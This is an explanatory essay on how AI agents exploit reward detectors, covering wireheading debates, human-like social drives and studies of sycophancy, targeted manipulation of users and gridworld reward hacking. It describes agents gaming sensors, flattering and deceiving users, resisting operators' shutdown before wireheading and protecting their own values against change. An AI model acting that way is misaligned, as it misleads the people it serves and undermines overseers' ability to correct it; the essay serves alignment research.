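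Many learning programs, however, explore by choosing at random some of the time. Suppose one choice in twenty is a photograph. The nineteen choices in between, which each please a person, bring the sum of the weights back to 1, and the net effect is that each photograph cuts the weight on "person pleased" by a tenth. The weight falls from 0.5 to 0.45, 0.405, 0.365 and 0.328, so four photographs, or about eighty choices, are enough. Rarer exploration only delays the change. Accidents have the same effect as exploration, and a robot in a home with framed family portraits will have many.

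The example also assumes that the robot can tell a photograph from a person. If the photograph fools its world model too, both features appear to be present, the prediction is right, and the weights don't change. The robot would then be mistaken about who is in the room, and better perception would correct the mistake.

### Which feature gets the credit

The equal split between the two weights was an assumption. If training had left 0.3 on "person pleased" and 0.7 on "smile visible", the robot would have preferred its first photograph to its next pleased person, by 0.65 to 0.60, without ever having tried a photograph. Its training record would have been just as good, because the weights would still add up to 1 and every prediction would still have been correct. Whether a planning agent aims at the detector therefore depends heavily on credit assignment, the process that determines which features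 of a situation gain value when a reward arrives.

Byrnes thinks that in the brain, to a first approximation, whatever thought is active at that moment gets the credit. This can go wrong. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett once felt butterflies in her stomach on a date and thought she was falling in love, but she was coming down with the flu. For the robot, the rule favours the smile, because the classifier responds as soon as the smile comes into view, while the robot may take a moment longer to conclude that the person is pleased. But if the robot was thinking of the person's pleasure while making the tea, that thought could also get credit.

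Byrnes adds some refinements, each of which could change whether the agent aims at the detector. One is that the learning system may connect some features to some outcomes more easily than to others. Rats readily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before an electric shock, and to feel nauseous at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they don't readily connect a taste with a shock or a sound with vomiting. He suggests that the part of the brain that predicts nausea may receive signals about taste but not sound. By the same logic, a robot whose value function received only raw images could learn to value only the smile.

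Learning can also be adjusted to the usual delay between cause and effect. Nausea puts an animal off what it tasted a few hours earlier, not seconds or days before, which matches how long bad food usually takes to make an animal sick. The neurons that represent tastes apparently stay in a special state for several hours after they fire, and nausea creates an aversion to the tastes whose neurons are in that state.

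The order of learning also matters, because the first good predictor tends to keep the credit. Byrnes relates this to blocking, which researchers have tested for in rats given cocaine and nicotine. If the robot spends its first weeks with picture books before it meets people, "smile visible" will already have a weight of 1, and "person pleased" will stay at 0. The robot will then bring tea only when it has no picture within reach.

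An agent also can't value something its world model doesn't represent. Byrnes points out that someone might enjoy a pattern if she came across it, but she can't want it or plan to find it until she has a concept of it. This protects agents from decoys they haven't thought of, but the protection shrinks as they learn more about the world.

### Is reward what agents pursue?

The wider debate is about whether trained agents resemble the reward planner at all. In slides for a 2026 symposium, De Font Reaulx traces some of the difficulty to the concept of reward, which has two roles. Reward has to supply the signals that update an agent, so it should be simple enough to be innate. It is also supposed to be what the agent tries to achieve, the source of basic value, and nothing guarantees that one thing can fill both roles.

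Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that reward does only the first job, strengthening whatever computations led up to it. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations at that moment concern rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens those. The robot may later learn that the button has this effect. But on Turner's account, that knowledge gives it no reason to press the button, since doing so would only make it press buttons more often and clean less.

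Turner argues that real agents don't explore enough for the textbook objection to hold. That objection cites proofs that reinforcement learning converges on the behaviour that earns the most reward, but the proofs assume an agent that keeps trying everything. An extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually draw such an agent there. A real agent that tried every available action would soon destroy itself.

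Others argue that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, and so produces agents that want it. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for agents that seek anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes but produced people who mostly want other things.

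Everitt and Hutter define an agent that maximises predicted reward and work out what it would do. Turner accepts their conclusion for such agents, including AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that chooses by searching over predicted rewards. But he doubts that ordinary training produces such agents.

Turner's argument is only partly reassuring about innate drives, because it covers the reward signal but not the cue. A robot that holds up photographs because it has come to like smiles is exploiting its detector, even though it isn't pursuing reward. Turner has since stressed that he never denied that agents find unintended ways to score well. His maze example shows how they might, since an agent that learned to seek red objects will go to a red object even when that object is no longer the goal.

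Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. For the robot, this could mean choosing between the photograph and a person who will be pleased but facing away from the camera. With weights of 0.5, the value planner gives the photograph 0.45 and the unseen pleased person 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10, so it would choose the photograph and look like a reward optimiser, although it only values smiles. A better test would use a decoy that fires the classifier but doesn't look like a smile to the robot, such as the cushion with the curved seam. A reward planner that knew about the seam would seek it out, while the value planner would not recognise it as a smile and would ignore it.

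The best objections to Turner's view concern agents that plan. AlphaZero chooses its moves by searching ahead and using a learned value function to rate the positions where the search stops. The further it searches, the more finished games it reaches, and their results are the actual reward. With enough search, any errors in the value function stop affecting its choice of move. Programs of this kind give up pieces or territory when they are ahead if that makes victory safer, because the reward depends only on the result and not on the margin. Turner replies that AlphaZero gets most of its skill from the learned value function and comparatively little from searching all the way to the reward.

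Both sides can agree that the answer depends on how much of a decision comes from predicted reward and how much from learned values. Many programs combine the two, adding up the reward their model predicts for the next few steps and using the value function only for what follows. If its reward predictions are right about photographs, a robot running such a program would treat the photograph as a reward planner does, because the photograph yields reward immediately. Whether it pursued an exploit that needed months of preparation would depend mainly on the value function. Mixed planners should therefore be most vulnerable to nearby decoys that yield reward quickly.

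Even training without a world model can produce an agent that follows the reward closely. Suppose a simple network without memory learns to choose the left of two levers because the left one gives reward. If the experimenter swaps the levers, the network keeps choosing the left one until much more training changes it. A network with memory, trained through many swaps and given information about which choices were rewarded, tries the wrong lever a few times after a swap and then switches, with no change to its weights. It has learned to track reward, although the algorithm that trained it contains no model. But the experiment offers nothing of value except reward, so it can't show whether the network would choose reward over something that reward had taught it to value.

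Another objection is that capable agents will understand what reward is and pursue it knowingly. Some proponents think people refuse the experience machine largely because they vividly imagine their families' grief, and that someone who could estimate her future experiences accurately would be more inclined to enter. Opponents point to highly capable people who put what they care about before their own pleasure. The opponents seem right that ability alone doesn't settle the question, because a better estimate of future reward changes an agent's decision only if the agent already chooses by future reward.

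Turner acknowledges that language models weaken one of his original arguments. He had assumed that an agent would form its values before it had any idea of reward. A language model is trained on text about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so it may already be thinking about reward when it receives one, and the reward can strengthen those thoughts. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard training won't produce it spontaneously.

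Byrnes argues that wireheading is possible but not inevitable. An agent will want reward for its own sake only if its world model contains a concept of reward and its credit assignment attaches value to that concept. He thinks this produces a weak version of the desire in people. Almost everyone wants to feel good but also cares about other things.

He worries much more about detector exploitation in general. He expects learning to keep making an agent's desires match its reward function more closely, including the function's errors, unless something interrupts the process. His 2026 *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* starts from a scenario in which brain-like AGI already exists and pursues its reward function, or something loosely related to it, with no concern for human welfare.

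The worked example supports Byrnes's emphasis on experience. The same value planner could end up with either preference, depending on whether it had encountered the decoy and how training had divided the credit beforehand. A general claim that agents pursue reward, or that they don't, would not have predicted both results.

### Avoiding a decoy through foresight

An agent that understands its own learning can anticipate this change and prevent it. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* calls this "deliberate incomplete exploration". Byrnes, for example, has never smoked, because he doesn't want to become addicted. Smoking might well score highly on his reward function, but his desires can't adjust to a reward he never receives.

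The robot could do the same. Suppose the person is upstairs on every other occasion, which raises the effort of pleasing her from 0.4 to 0.6. Pleasing her then scores 0.40 and the photograph 0.45. A value planner that considers one choice at a time will use the photograph when she is upstairs and please her when she is downstairs. This produces the alternation in the table without random exploration. After six rounds, the robot will hold up the photograph even when she is in the same room.

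A robot that looks further ahead can use its present values to add up the consequences. Using the photograph six times saves it 0.05 each time, or 0.30 in total. If the person then stays downstairs for good, the changed robot will still use the photograph every time, which the present robot rates 0.15 lower than pleasing her. By the third such occasion, the total loss exceeds the saving, so the robot climbs the stairs.

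To do this, the robot needs a good model of photographs and must also predict how rewards will change its own values. That change can be delayed. If the robot used only four photographs, the weight on "person pleased" would be 0.387 after the fourth round, which would seem well above the threshold of 0.35. But its expectations of pleased people would still be too high, and three more pleased people would bring the weight just below the threshold. A robot that waited to see its preferences shift before giving up photographs would therefore stop too late.

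The robot must also care about what happens later. Byrnes gives the example of a man who is years into a nuclear disarmament project when somebody offers him a drug or a meditation workshop that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He will refuse because accepting would wreck the project. Byrnes considers such a refusal a strong default for any agent with goals about the distant future, but not a certainty. People fear brainwashing, and some radical teenagers tell their friends to shoot them if they ever become conservative, but many adults are glad that their desires have changed with age. An agent's other desires can lead it to accept or even seek such changes.

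An agent can use foresight to protect whatever values it has at the time, so foresight helps only if those values are good. A robot that already prefers photographs could foresee that its preference would change if it spent a month without them, among people whose smiles it couldn't see. It could then avoid that month for the same reason that Byrnes avoids cigarettes. A capable program might also be able to protect its values more directly than people can, such as by reducing its own learning rate.

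Foresight can make a reward planner dangerous to the people around it. Byrnes points out that an agent considering wireheading would predict that its operators will shut it down and repair the fault, so a plan that also stops them from interfering would score higher. He thinks this could lead an agent to seize control of its surroundings before wireheading, so he rejects the reassuring view of a wireheading machine as a harmless addict.

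Even a robot with good values and foresight can avoid only the decoys it recognises. In the example, the robot knew the photograph was a decoy, so it could decide to leave it in the drawer. A portrait in the hallway, or a guest who smiles out of politeness, would shift the same weights without the robot making a choice.

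## How could an agent set off its social drives without the social situation?

The household robot with the smile classifier resembles a design that Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed in 2001. He wrote that intelligent machines should have an innate love for all humans. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the trained recogniser into more complex machines, which would receive positive reinforcement when people were happy and negative reinforcement when they were unhappy. The recogniser is the detector in this design, and human happiness is the intended situation.

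### The dispute over smiles

Hibbard (2003), in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, that such a machine would be satisfied with "euphoride", a hypothetical drug that makes people blissful, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work as long as it lacked the power to replace people with mannequins, or expected to lose the fight if it tried.

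Yudkowsky later made the objection in a book chapter, using smiley faces instead of mannequins. He asked whether a network trained to tell smiling people from frowning ones would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as smiling, and whether a superintelligence hard-wired with such a network would cover the galaxy with such pictures. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later critique, quotes his answer that an AI with superhuman intelligence and its own nanotechnology might be able to do that.

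Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, replied that anyone who could build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a person, and that tiny smiley faces certainly wouldn't fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he added that Yudkowsky's assumptions contradicted each other, because they described a machine that was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but couldn't tell a smiley face from a human one.

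In *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) answered that the machine doesn't check its code and hand it back if the code does the wrong thing. He thought a far larger network trained on the same examples could make the same mistake, because it is a mistake only relative to what the programmers intended. At first the machine can't make tiny smiling faces, so its trainers never get to mark one as an error. Once it can, the trainers' frowns count for little against a vast number of tiny smiles.

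Yudkowsky's argument about contradiction is stronger than Hibbard's, at least for the 2001 design. The world model that plans is separate from the detector that gives out reward, and the engineers would have frozen the detector when machines were still simple. The agent can know that a smiley face isn't a person while its detector scores the smiley face as a happy person. *Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses the same passage from Hibbard as an example of how such a design goes wrong.

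Hibbard is right that smiley faces are an easy case, since a good recogniser would reject them. But telling two things apart doesn't settle which should count. A smile on a badly burned face also looks unlike the smiles in a training set, and it should count. A better recogniser doesn't help against the drug either, because the people who take it are smiling and may really feel happy.

Yudkowsky also assumes that the agent seeks out whatever its detector scores highest. A reward planner would do that if its world model were good enough, but a value planner with no experience of tiny faces might have no interest in them.

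By 2006 Hibbard had moved to a design whose recogniser keeps learning. One set of processes learns to recognise people and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognises. Another set learns behaviour, reinforced by human happiness as the first set currently defines it. This partly answers the complaint about the machine's youth, since people could correct the recogniser after new decoys appeared. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs, which seems too harsh, but the new one does give the agent something else to exploit. If the recogniser ever accepts a mannequin as a person, the mannequin's "agreement" can help the next mannequin be accepted too.

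### How Byrnes thinks human social drives work

People have something like Hibbard's drive, but most don't try to satisfy it with mannequins. To explain how the human version works, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) proposes a circuit in the Steering Subsystem that responds to other people's feelings, even though that subsystem contains no concept of a person.

The circuit starts with crude innate detectors for faces, human voices, a human gait and soft touch. Byrnes thinks that these all switch on a single signal, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. (A conspecific is a member of the same species.) His main reason for believing in such detectors is that nearly all animals have innate behaviours toward their own kind, such as mating, fighting and parenting. He doesn't know where the flag is in the brain, but guesses that it is a group of cells in the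 hypothalamus. An experimenter could look for it by finding the face detector and then testing the places it sends signals to.

Learned predictors then extend the flag to new triggers, as they do with the fear of spiders, so just thinking of an absent friend can switch it on.

The next step, from detecting a person to detecting that person's feelings, depends on attention. The brain has predictors that link the conscious sense of a feeling to the bodily state itself, for instance the sense of being stressed to actual stress. Byrnes suggests that they learn only while a person attends to their own body, so what they learn is almost trivial. When the flag comes on, it cuts off that attention for a fraction of a second. If Ahmed has just noticed Zoe, he is thinking about her, and any feeling that becomes active in his world model is one that fits her. The predictors respond as they always do,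 and the Steering Subsystem treats their output as information about how Zoe feels. Ahmed needn't imagine being Zoe, as long as his concept of her is linked to the concept of stress.

Two more signals determine what the circuit does with this report. One places the other person on a scale from friend to enemy. The other is a jump in physiological arousal, which tracks how much is at stake in the encounter. A boss and a neighbour may both be friends, but the boss's moods matter more. Byrnes describes all this in words and diagrams. A simplified version as a formula would be

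social reward = flag × friendship × stakes × apparent pleasure

The flag is 1 or 0. Friendship is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, stakes are zero or more, and apparent pleasure is negative when the other person seems to suffer.

Byrnes sorts the rewards from this circuit by whether the other person is thinking about the recipient. If Ahmed sees that a friend is happy or in pain, and she isn't thinking about him, he gets Sympathy Reward. If she is thinking about him, he gets Approval Reward. For enemies the signs are reversed, so Ahmed enjoys their suffering and wants to provoke them.

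He is very confident about the innate cues and the learned predictors, and fairly confident about the trick of attention, but he calls the specific social drives built from them "much more new and speculative". Nobody appears to have identified the neurons that would carry the flag or the friend signal, so the circuit is still a hypothesis about human brains. It is, however, concrete enough as a design for an artificial agent to be examined for weaknesses. An agent might learn to change any factor in the formula without helping anyone.

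### Errors about who counts as a person

The flag can come on for things that aren't people. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the silly example of somebody who works to improve the welfare of teddy bears. It also gives the real example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who tried to help the company's chatbot LaMDA because he believed it was sentient. Whether such cases are errors depends on what really has feelings, and people disagree about insects as well as chatbots.

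Fondness for a doll or a fictional character becomes exploitation only when someone learns that it brings some of the rewards of company and turns to it for that reason. The formula implies that a person looking for easy Sympathy Reward should surround himself with imaginary beings who are always delighted. Byrnes notices this but struggles to find examples. People don't usually want films whose characters are happy throughout. If anything, he finds the reverse in people who can't stop worrying that insects may be suffering on a huge scale.

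Culture may also affect what the flag responds to. Byrnes speculates that before roughly 1300 to 800 BC, adults in the Near East reacted to realistic images as if they were alive, which would explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed the statues of their gods and took them to visit other statues. If he is right, the same innate cues produced very different ideas of who counts as a person, so it would be hard to predict whom an artificial agent with these cues would come to care about.

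*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests that ordinary machine learning could supply an artificial agent's innate cues, since good detectors of human speech already exist. It also suggests that the agent could acquire Sympathy Reward by watching a lot of YouTube. But a detector that must respond to recorded people during training can't screen out recordings as decoys afterwards. Another part of the agent would have to learn that the person in the video can't be helped and that replaying the clip makes nobody happier.

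### Ways to escape sympathy

The opposite error is to feel nothing for someone who is suffering. The agent has an incentive to make this error, because a friend's pain brings negative reward and anything that stops the circuit from firing brings relief. *Social drives 1* lists five ways sympathy can fail, and each changes one factor in the formula. As an illustration, suppose a friend's suffering counts as −10, and friendship and stakes both start at 1.

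| What the observer does | Flag | Friendship | Stakes | Apparent pleasure | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watches her suffer | 1 | 1 | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| Relieves her suffering | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Looks away and thinks of something else | 0 | 1 | 1 | −10 | 0 |
| Sees her as an object or an automaton | 0 | 1 | 1 | −10 | 0 |
| Decides that she is unimportant | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | −10 | −2 |
| Persuades himself that she is fine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
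| Comes to see her as an enemy | 1 | −1 | 1 | −10 | +10 |

Looking away gives the agent exactly as much reward as helping her, and it is usually less work. Coming to see her as an enemy gives more reward than either. Byrnes thinks people do all five of these things, often without noticing, because they drift toward whichever way of seeing the situation feels better.

He therefore finds it more puzzling that anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend. He attributes this partly to Approval Reward, which leads people to like thinking of themselves as compassionate because others admire compassion. Anxiety can also draw attention back to a problem, and love and a general drive to spend time with other people may help too. If these explanations are right, Sympathy Reward alone would be a poor drive to give a machine, since it would teach the machine to avoid people in distress.

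Psychologists dispute how much of human callousness comes from failing to see others as human. *Intergroup preference, not dehumanization, explains social biases in emotion attribution* (Enock, Tipper and Over, 2021) presents one side. In terms of Byrnes's circuit, its conclusion would put the bias in the friendship factor, not the flag.

Byrnes suggests making an artificial agent's friend signal always positive, which would remove the last row of the table. The agent could still oppose bullies out of concern for their victims. However, an agent that never feels spite might be worse at recognizing it in others, because it reads other people's feelings through its own. Even if that problem can be solved, the change would not affect the other rows of the table.

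Sympathy also lets other people exploit the agent. Anyone who can convincingly fake distress can manipulate someone who cares about them.

### Flattery, forced praise and imagined admirers

Byrnes explains Approval Reward without adding another mechanism. When Zoe makes eye contact with Ahmed, or walks up to him and says hello, a detector in his brainstem fires and his circuit registers how she feels. She is also thinking about him at that moment. Because the circuit so often fires at moments like these, Ahmed learns to want Zoe to feel good about him in particular. Byrnes thinks this one desire leads people to seek credit, avoid blame, pursue status and follow the norms of those they admire.

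But the circuit doesn't check what Zoe is pleased about. It responds whenever she is pleased and paying attention to Ahmed at the same time, so flattery can set it off. If Ahmed tells her that her terrible novel is a masterpiece, she looks at him with delight. A designer who gives an agent this drive presumably wants it to do things that people would approve of if they knew all the facts. Zoe's delight is real, but it is a decoy because she doesn't know that the novel is terrible.

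An agent with power over people could force them to praise it. How rewarding the agent finds this praise depends on how well it reads faces, because the circuit responds to how the other person seems to feel. If the agent has learned to recognise fear behind a smile, praise from a frightened person brings little reward.

An agent could avoid that difficulty by manufacturing real approval. Byrnes imagines a superintelligence that wants people to admire it. It brainwashes them into adoring fans, then alters their brains so that they can feel more adulation than any human has felt. Their admiration is sincere, so even a detector that read emotions perfectly would confirm it. Yudkowsky's euphoride raises the same problem with bliss instead of admiration.

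Without any brain surgery, an agent that wants to follow social norms could shift those norms, year by year, toward whatever else it wants. Byrnes replies that human culture drifts because no one controls it, whereas a single far-sighted agent would notice the pattern in its own conduct and could object to it. He now thinks the problem isn't hopeless in principle, but still lists it as a way the plan could fail in practice.

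People could get plenty of approval by forming small groups whose members praise one another all day. Byrnes tentatively suggests that they mostly don't because admiration counts for more when an encounter feels important. If Zoe will admire Ahmed whatever he does, talking to her stops feeling important, so he takes her for granted and looks for someone harder to impress. People also have to give up things they want if they keep deferring to somebody else's wishes. A programmer who copied the drive for approval but left out the loss of interest in easy admiration would remove one of the things that limit the drive in people.

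The easiest way to get admiration is to imagine it. Because the learned predictors can fire the circuit from a thought, Ahmed gets a faint reward just by picturing how he would look to someone he admires. Byrnes guesses that some people do this ten thousand times a day, mostly without realising it, and he calls the feeling pride. The imagined person needn't be alive or even real, and people can care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character.

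By a strict reading of the definition, pride is detector exploitation, because a learned habit fires the approval detector while nobody is approving of anything. Yet Byrnes regards pride as the most useful part of the system, since it lets a person behave well when no one is watching. If the detector's intended situation is defined as conduct that informed people would approve of, then a person who acts honestly in private while imagining an admirer isn't exploiting the detector, but a person who daydreams of being applauded for something they haven't done is.

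### Honesty and the appearance of honesty

What an agent comes to take pride in therefore matters a great deal. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, July 2026) describes two routes to pride, using a wine lover called Bob as the example. On the "person-first" route, Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire people who know about wine, so he learns about wine and feels proud of it. On the "desire-first" route, Bob loves drinking wine, so he finds other enthusiasts exciting, comes to admire them, and ends up proud to be the sort of person they would admire. Byrnes regards the two routes as ends of a spectrum.

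For a machine, the person-first route looks easier to control, since programmers could choose whose approval counts. Suppose they choose a man called Hugh and use a video classifier to recognise him. The classifier is another detector that a good enough fake of Hugh might set off. Hugh values honesty, so he approves when the agent is honest, but he also approves when it only seems honest. The agent therefore sees his approval on all these occasions, even though it was not always honest. Byrnes expects such an agent to want to come across well to Hugh, and to lie and cheat if necessary.

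He thinks that "coming across as honest" is also easier to learn than honesty. A world model learns by predicting what happens next, and what Hugh does next depends on how the agent's words come across to him. Whether they are true may not affect his expression for weeks. So the agent is likely to form a good concept of seeming honest before one of being honest, and the reward can be credited to whichever concept is available when it arrives. Seeming honest corresponds to the visible smile in the robot example, and being honest corresponds to the person being pleased.

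Byrnes doubts that the agent would learn sincere goodness before it learned dishonest ways to win approval. If it did, a designer could stop some of the updating before the agent discovered the dishonest ways. Byrnes gives no experimental evidence for his view, and the order could differ between training environments. For example, if Hugh checked every answer immediately, truth would predict his reactions as well as appearances do.

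Byrnes prefers the desire-first route. He would give the agent an innate dislike of confusion and an innate pleasure in understanding. An agent that loves clarity may come to admire people who are clear and truthful, and then take pride in being like them. The two drives would not make the agent honest by themselves, because any agent with goals already has reason to avoid confusion.

He suspects that a second mechanism helps, a kind of cross-talk between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about other people. He used to describe it as a mistaken belief that others share one's tastes. An intelligent agent would soon correct such a belief, and he now leans toward a mechanism that doesn't require a mistake. He is "still quite uncertain" about the details and considers the question very important.

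The main evidence for this route is Byrnes's own character. He believes the route explains why he is careful to be honest and eager to share what he works out, and he sees the same temperament in other people who do good work in the field. He admits that familiarity probably makes the idea more attractive to him. He also has an imaginary pessimist ask whether anyone should expect such a convoluted arrangement to survive new technology and enormous power.

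A drive to understand needs a detector too, and the obvious cue is the feeling that things make sense. People can get that feeling from a neat but false theory, or by avoiding evidence that would confuse them. An agent could exploit this drive without anyone to flatter. It would then share its false theories sincerely, which is safer than lying but not what the designer wanted.

### When nobody can catch the agent

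Another objection, which applies to both routes, is that social drives may restrain people only because they might be caught. Byrnes debates this with himself, writing as both a pessimist and an optimist.

The pessimist starts from Byrnes's own experience. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being caught and feeling ashamed, because being caught is at least faintly plausible. A superintelligence could find lies whose discovery was inconceivable, and then nothing would stop it from telling them. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation among people of similar power who can shame one another, but it would fail between a superintelligence and humanity.

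The optimist argues that someone who wants to be worthy of a fictional hero, such as a cartoon character, can't become so by brainwashing the hero. The pessimist replies that pride needs occasional contact with reality. People's thinking and behavior tend to deteriorate in isolation or when they hold unchecked power over others. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he led Singapore for three decades and, by Byrnes's account, stayed fairly sane and humble. But he is only one politician, and Byrnes notes that his power was never absolute.

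The optimist then suggests that if people need these reminders, a programmer might find the mechanism and adjust it. The pessimist doubts this would work. If real reactions keep updating the agent's sense of what is good, the agent will eventually meet situations where those reactions mislead it. If the updating stops, the agent's concepts will still change as it learns about the world, and its old sense of what is good will no longer mean what it used to.

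The optimist's best argument comes from a closer look at the original experience. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind. Yet when he is sure he is right, he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public, though he knows some of them will think less of him. If he feared disapproval, the disagreement should bother him more than the lie. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and that he fears failing by that standard.

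He also distinguishes this from caution, since an agent that merely fears being caught will wait until it has an excellent plan. He tentatively concludes that some motives of the virtuous kind survive extreme differences in power, but that this "only happens in a certain kind of setup", probably on the desire-first route. He says the ideas in the July 2026 essay are new to him and need a lot of scrutiny.

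The argument from disagreement shows that Byrnes isn't simply maximising the approval of whoever is in the room, but he could still be seeking the approval of people he admires more, who value honesty and might hear about the disagreement. To test this, an experimenter would need to control the agent's beliefs about being observed, which is possible with a small artificial agent but very hard with a person.

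### Systems trained on human reactions

Direct experiments on social drives appear to be scarce, so the closest evidence comes from language models trained on people's ratings. A rating is a detector of approval, and it is meant to respond when the model has served the user well.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and bad ideas. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good and the users who tried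 it seemed to like it. OpenAI changed several things at once, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings.

Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied the detector itself in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The 11 leading models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, those who talked to a flattering model became more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. They rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the model more. Ratings like these would reward a model for flattery that leaves its users worse off.

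In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, in settings that included therapy-like conversations and help with bookings. The models learned to manipulate and deceive the users when this earned better feedback. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them. They behaved properly with nearly everyone else, so an average over all users would hardly show the problem. Since the users were simulated, the result shows that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often real users would reward it.

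In earlier work, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found flattery in five AI assistants across four kinds of task. Both people and the models trained to predict people's preferences sometimes rated a well-written answer that agreed with the user above a correct one.

Researchers have also used facial expressions, but with systems that had little chance to cheat. Jaques and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via Social Awareness*, recorded people's faces as they looked at sketches drawn by a neural network, and used the expressions to steer the network toward sketches that people enjoyed. Independent judges rated the new sketches higher than the old ones. Cui and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a network to infer from an onlooker's face how well an agent was doing at a simple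 task. The sketching network could affect a face only by drawing something. It couldn't cover a camera, hold up a photograph or frighten anyone into smiling, so its good results are weak evidence about a household robot that could do all three.

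## Have artificial agents been seen to exploit their drives and sensors?

Artificial agents have exploited both their sensors and their drives in small simulated worlds. Almost all of these agents were model-free, meaning they didn't plan with a world model. Researchers can give an agent the chance to cheat in such a world by placing a decoy or a switch within easy reach. They can also keep an exact true score, because the program that runs the world stores its full state.

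### Tomatoes and a bucket

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of grid worlds, including one where the agent looks after tomato plants. The agent waters a plant by walking onto its tile, and at each step every watered plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out. The agent's reward is the number of plants that look watered to it, while its true score is the number that are watered. One tile has a bucket, and while the agent stands there with the bucket over its head, every plant looks watered to it.

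An agent that spends a whole 100-step episode under the bucket collects the maximum reward at every step, but a plant watered at the start has only about a 5 per cent chance (0.97^100) of lasting to the end.

Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. They repeated the training 20 times and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. Both learned to earn high rewards by altering their observations instead of watering, and their true scores were poor.

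This is input tampering, which theory predicts for an agent that maximises reward. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the test may seem unfair. The agent can't tell from its experience whether the bucket is a trick or a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary learners find a nearby exploit through random moves, but not that they prefer the exploit to a task they understand.

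The same set includes a boat race in which the agent receives a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. Stepping back and forth on one arrow earns as much reward as sailing around the track, and both algorithms learned to step back and forth. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) have since tested language models in text versions of these worlds.

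### Dirt under a rug

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a world where the agent can fool a sensor without touching it. A cleaning robot moves around a 25-cell grid with four dirty cells and one bin. It can vacuum up one piece of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, and the robot earns reward when the count rises. The true score counts only the dirt that reaches the bin. The rug is a decoy, since the sensor works normally but can't detect dirt underneath it.

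Osei first compared two hand-written programs on 20 random layouts and found that they scored almost the same on the sensor. One covered all the dirt and averaged 24.0 on the sensor, with a true score of 0. The other carried dirt to the bin and averaged 23.9, with a true score of 3.6 out of 4.

A learning agent then trained for 500 episodes on a single layout, using a deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network). By the end it scored 23 on the sensor and 0 out of 4 on the true score. It had covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none, even though its training included a small bonus for carrying dirt toward the bin.

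The published figures don't quite agree. The sensor count starts at 20, so a score of 23 is a rise of three. Two rugs account for two of these, and the robot presumably picked up a third piece and never delivered it. But Osei's own accounts give a rise of only two.

Osei also trained an agent with a penalty of 2 for each piece of dirt it covered and for any dirt it was still carrying at the end. This agent covered nothing and delivered two pieces. Osei says it abandoned no dirt, but the agent's accounts include one abandoned piece.

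The penalty probably explains only part of the improvement, because half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the program's memory, and the agent slid back toward its old behaviour. The study tested only one agent of each kind on one layout, so it shows that this kind of exploitation can happen but not how often.

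### Curious agents and the noisy television

The tomato and cleaning agents had rewards tied to a task. Designers also give agents innate drives that have no task attached, and the best known is curiosity. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), each agent had a network that predicted what it would see after its next action. The reward was the prediction error:

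reward = (predicted view − actual view)²

Here a "view" is a list of numbers that summarises the image. The reward is meant for encounters with something the agent can learn about. As the network learns a place, its errors there shrink, the reward drops to almost nothing, and the agent moves on.

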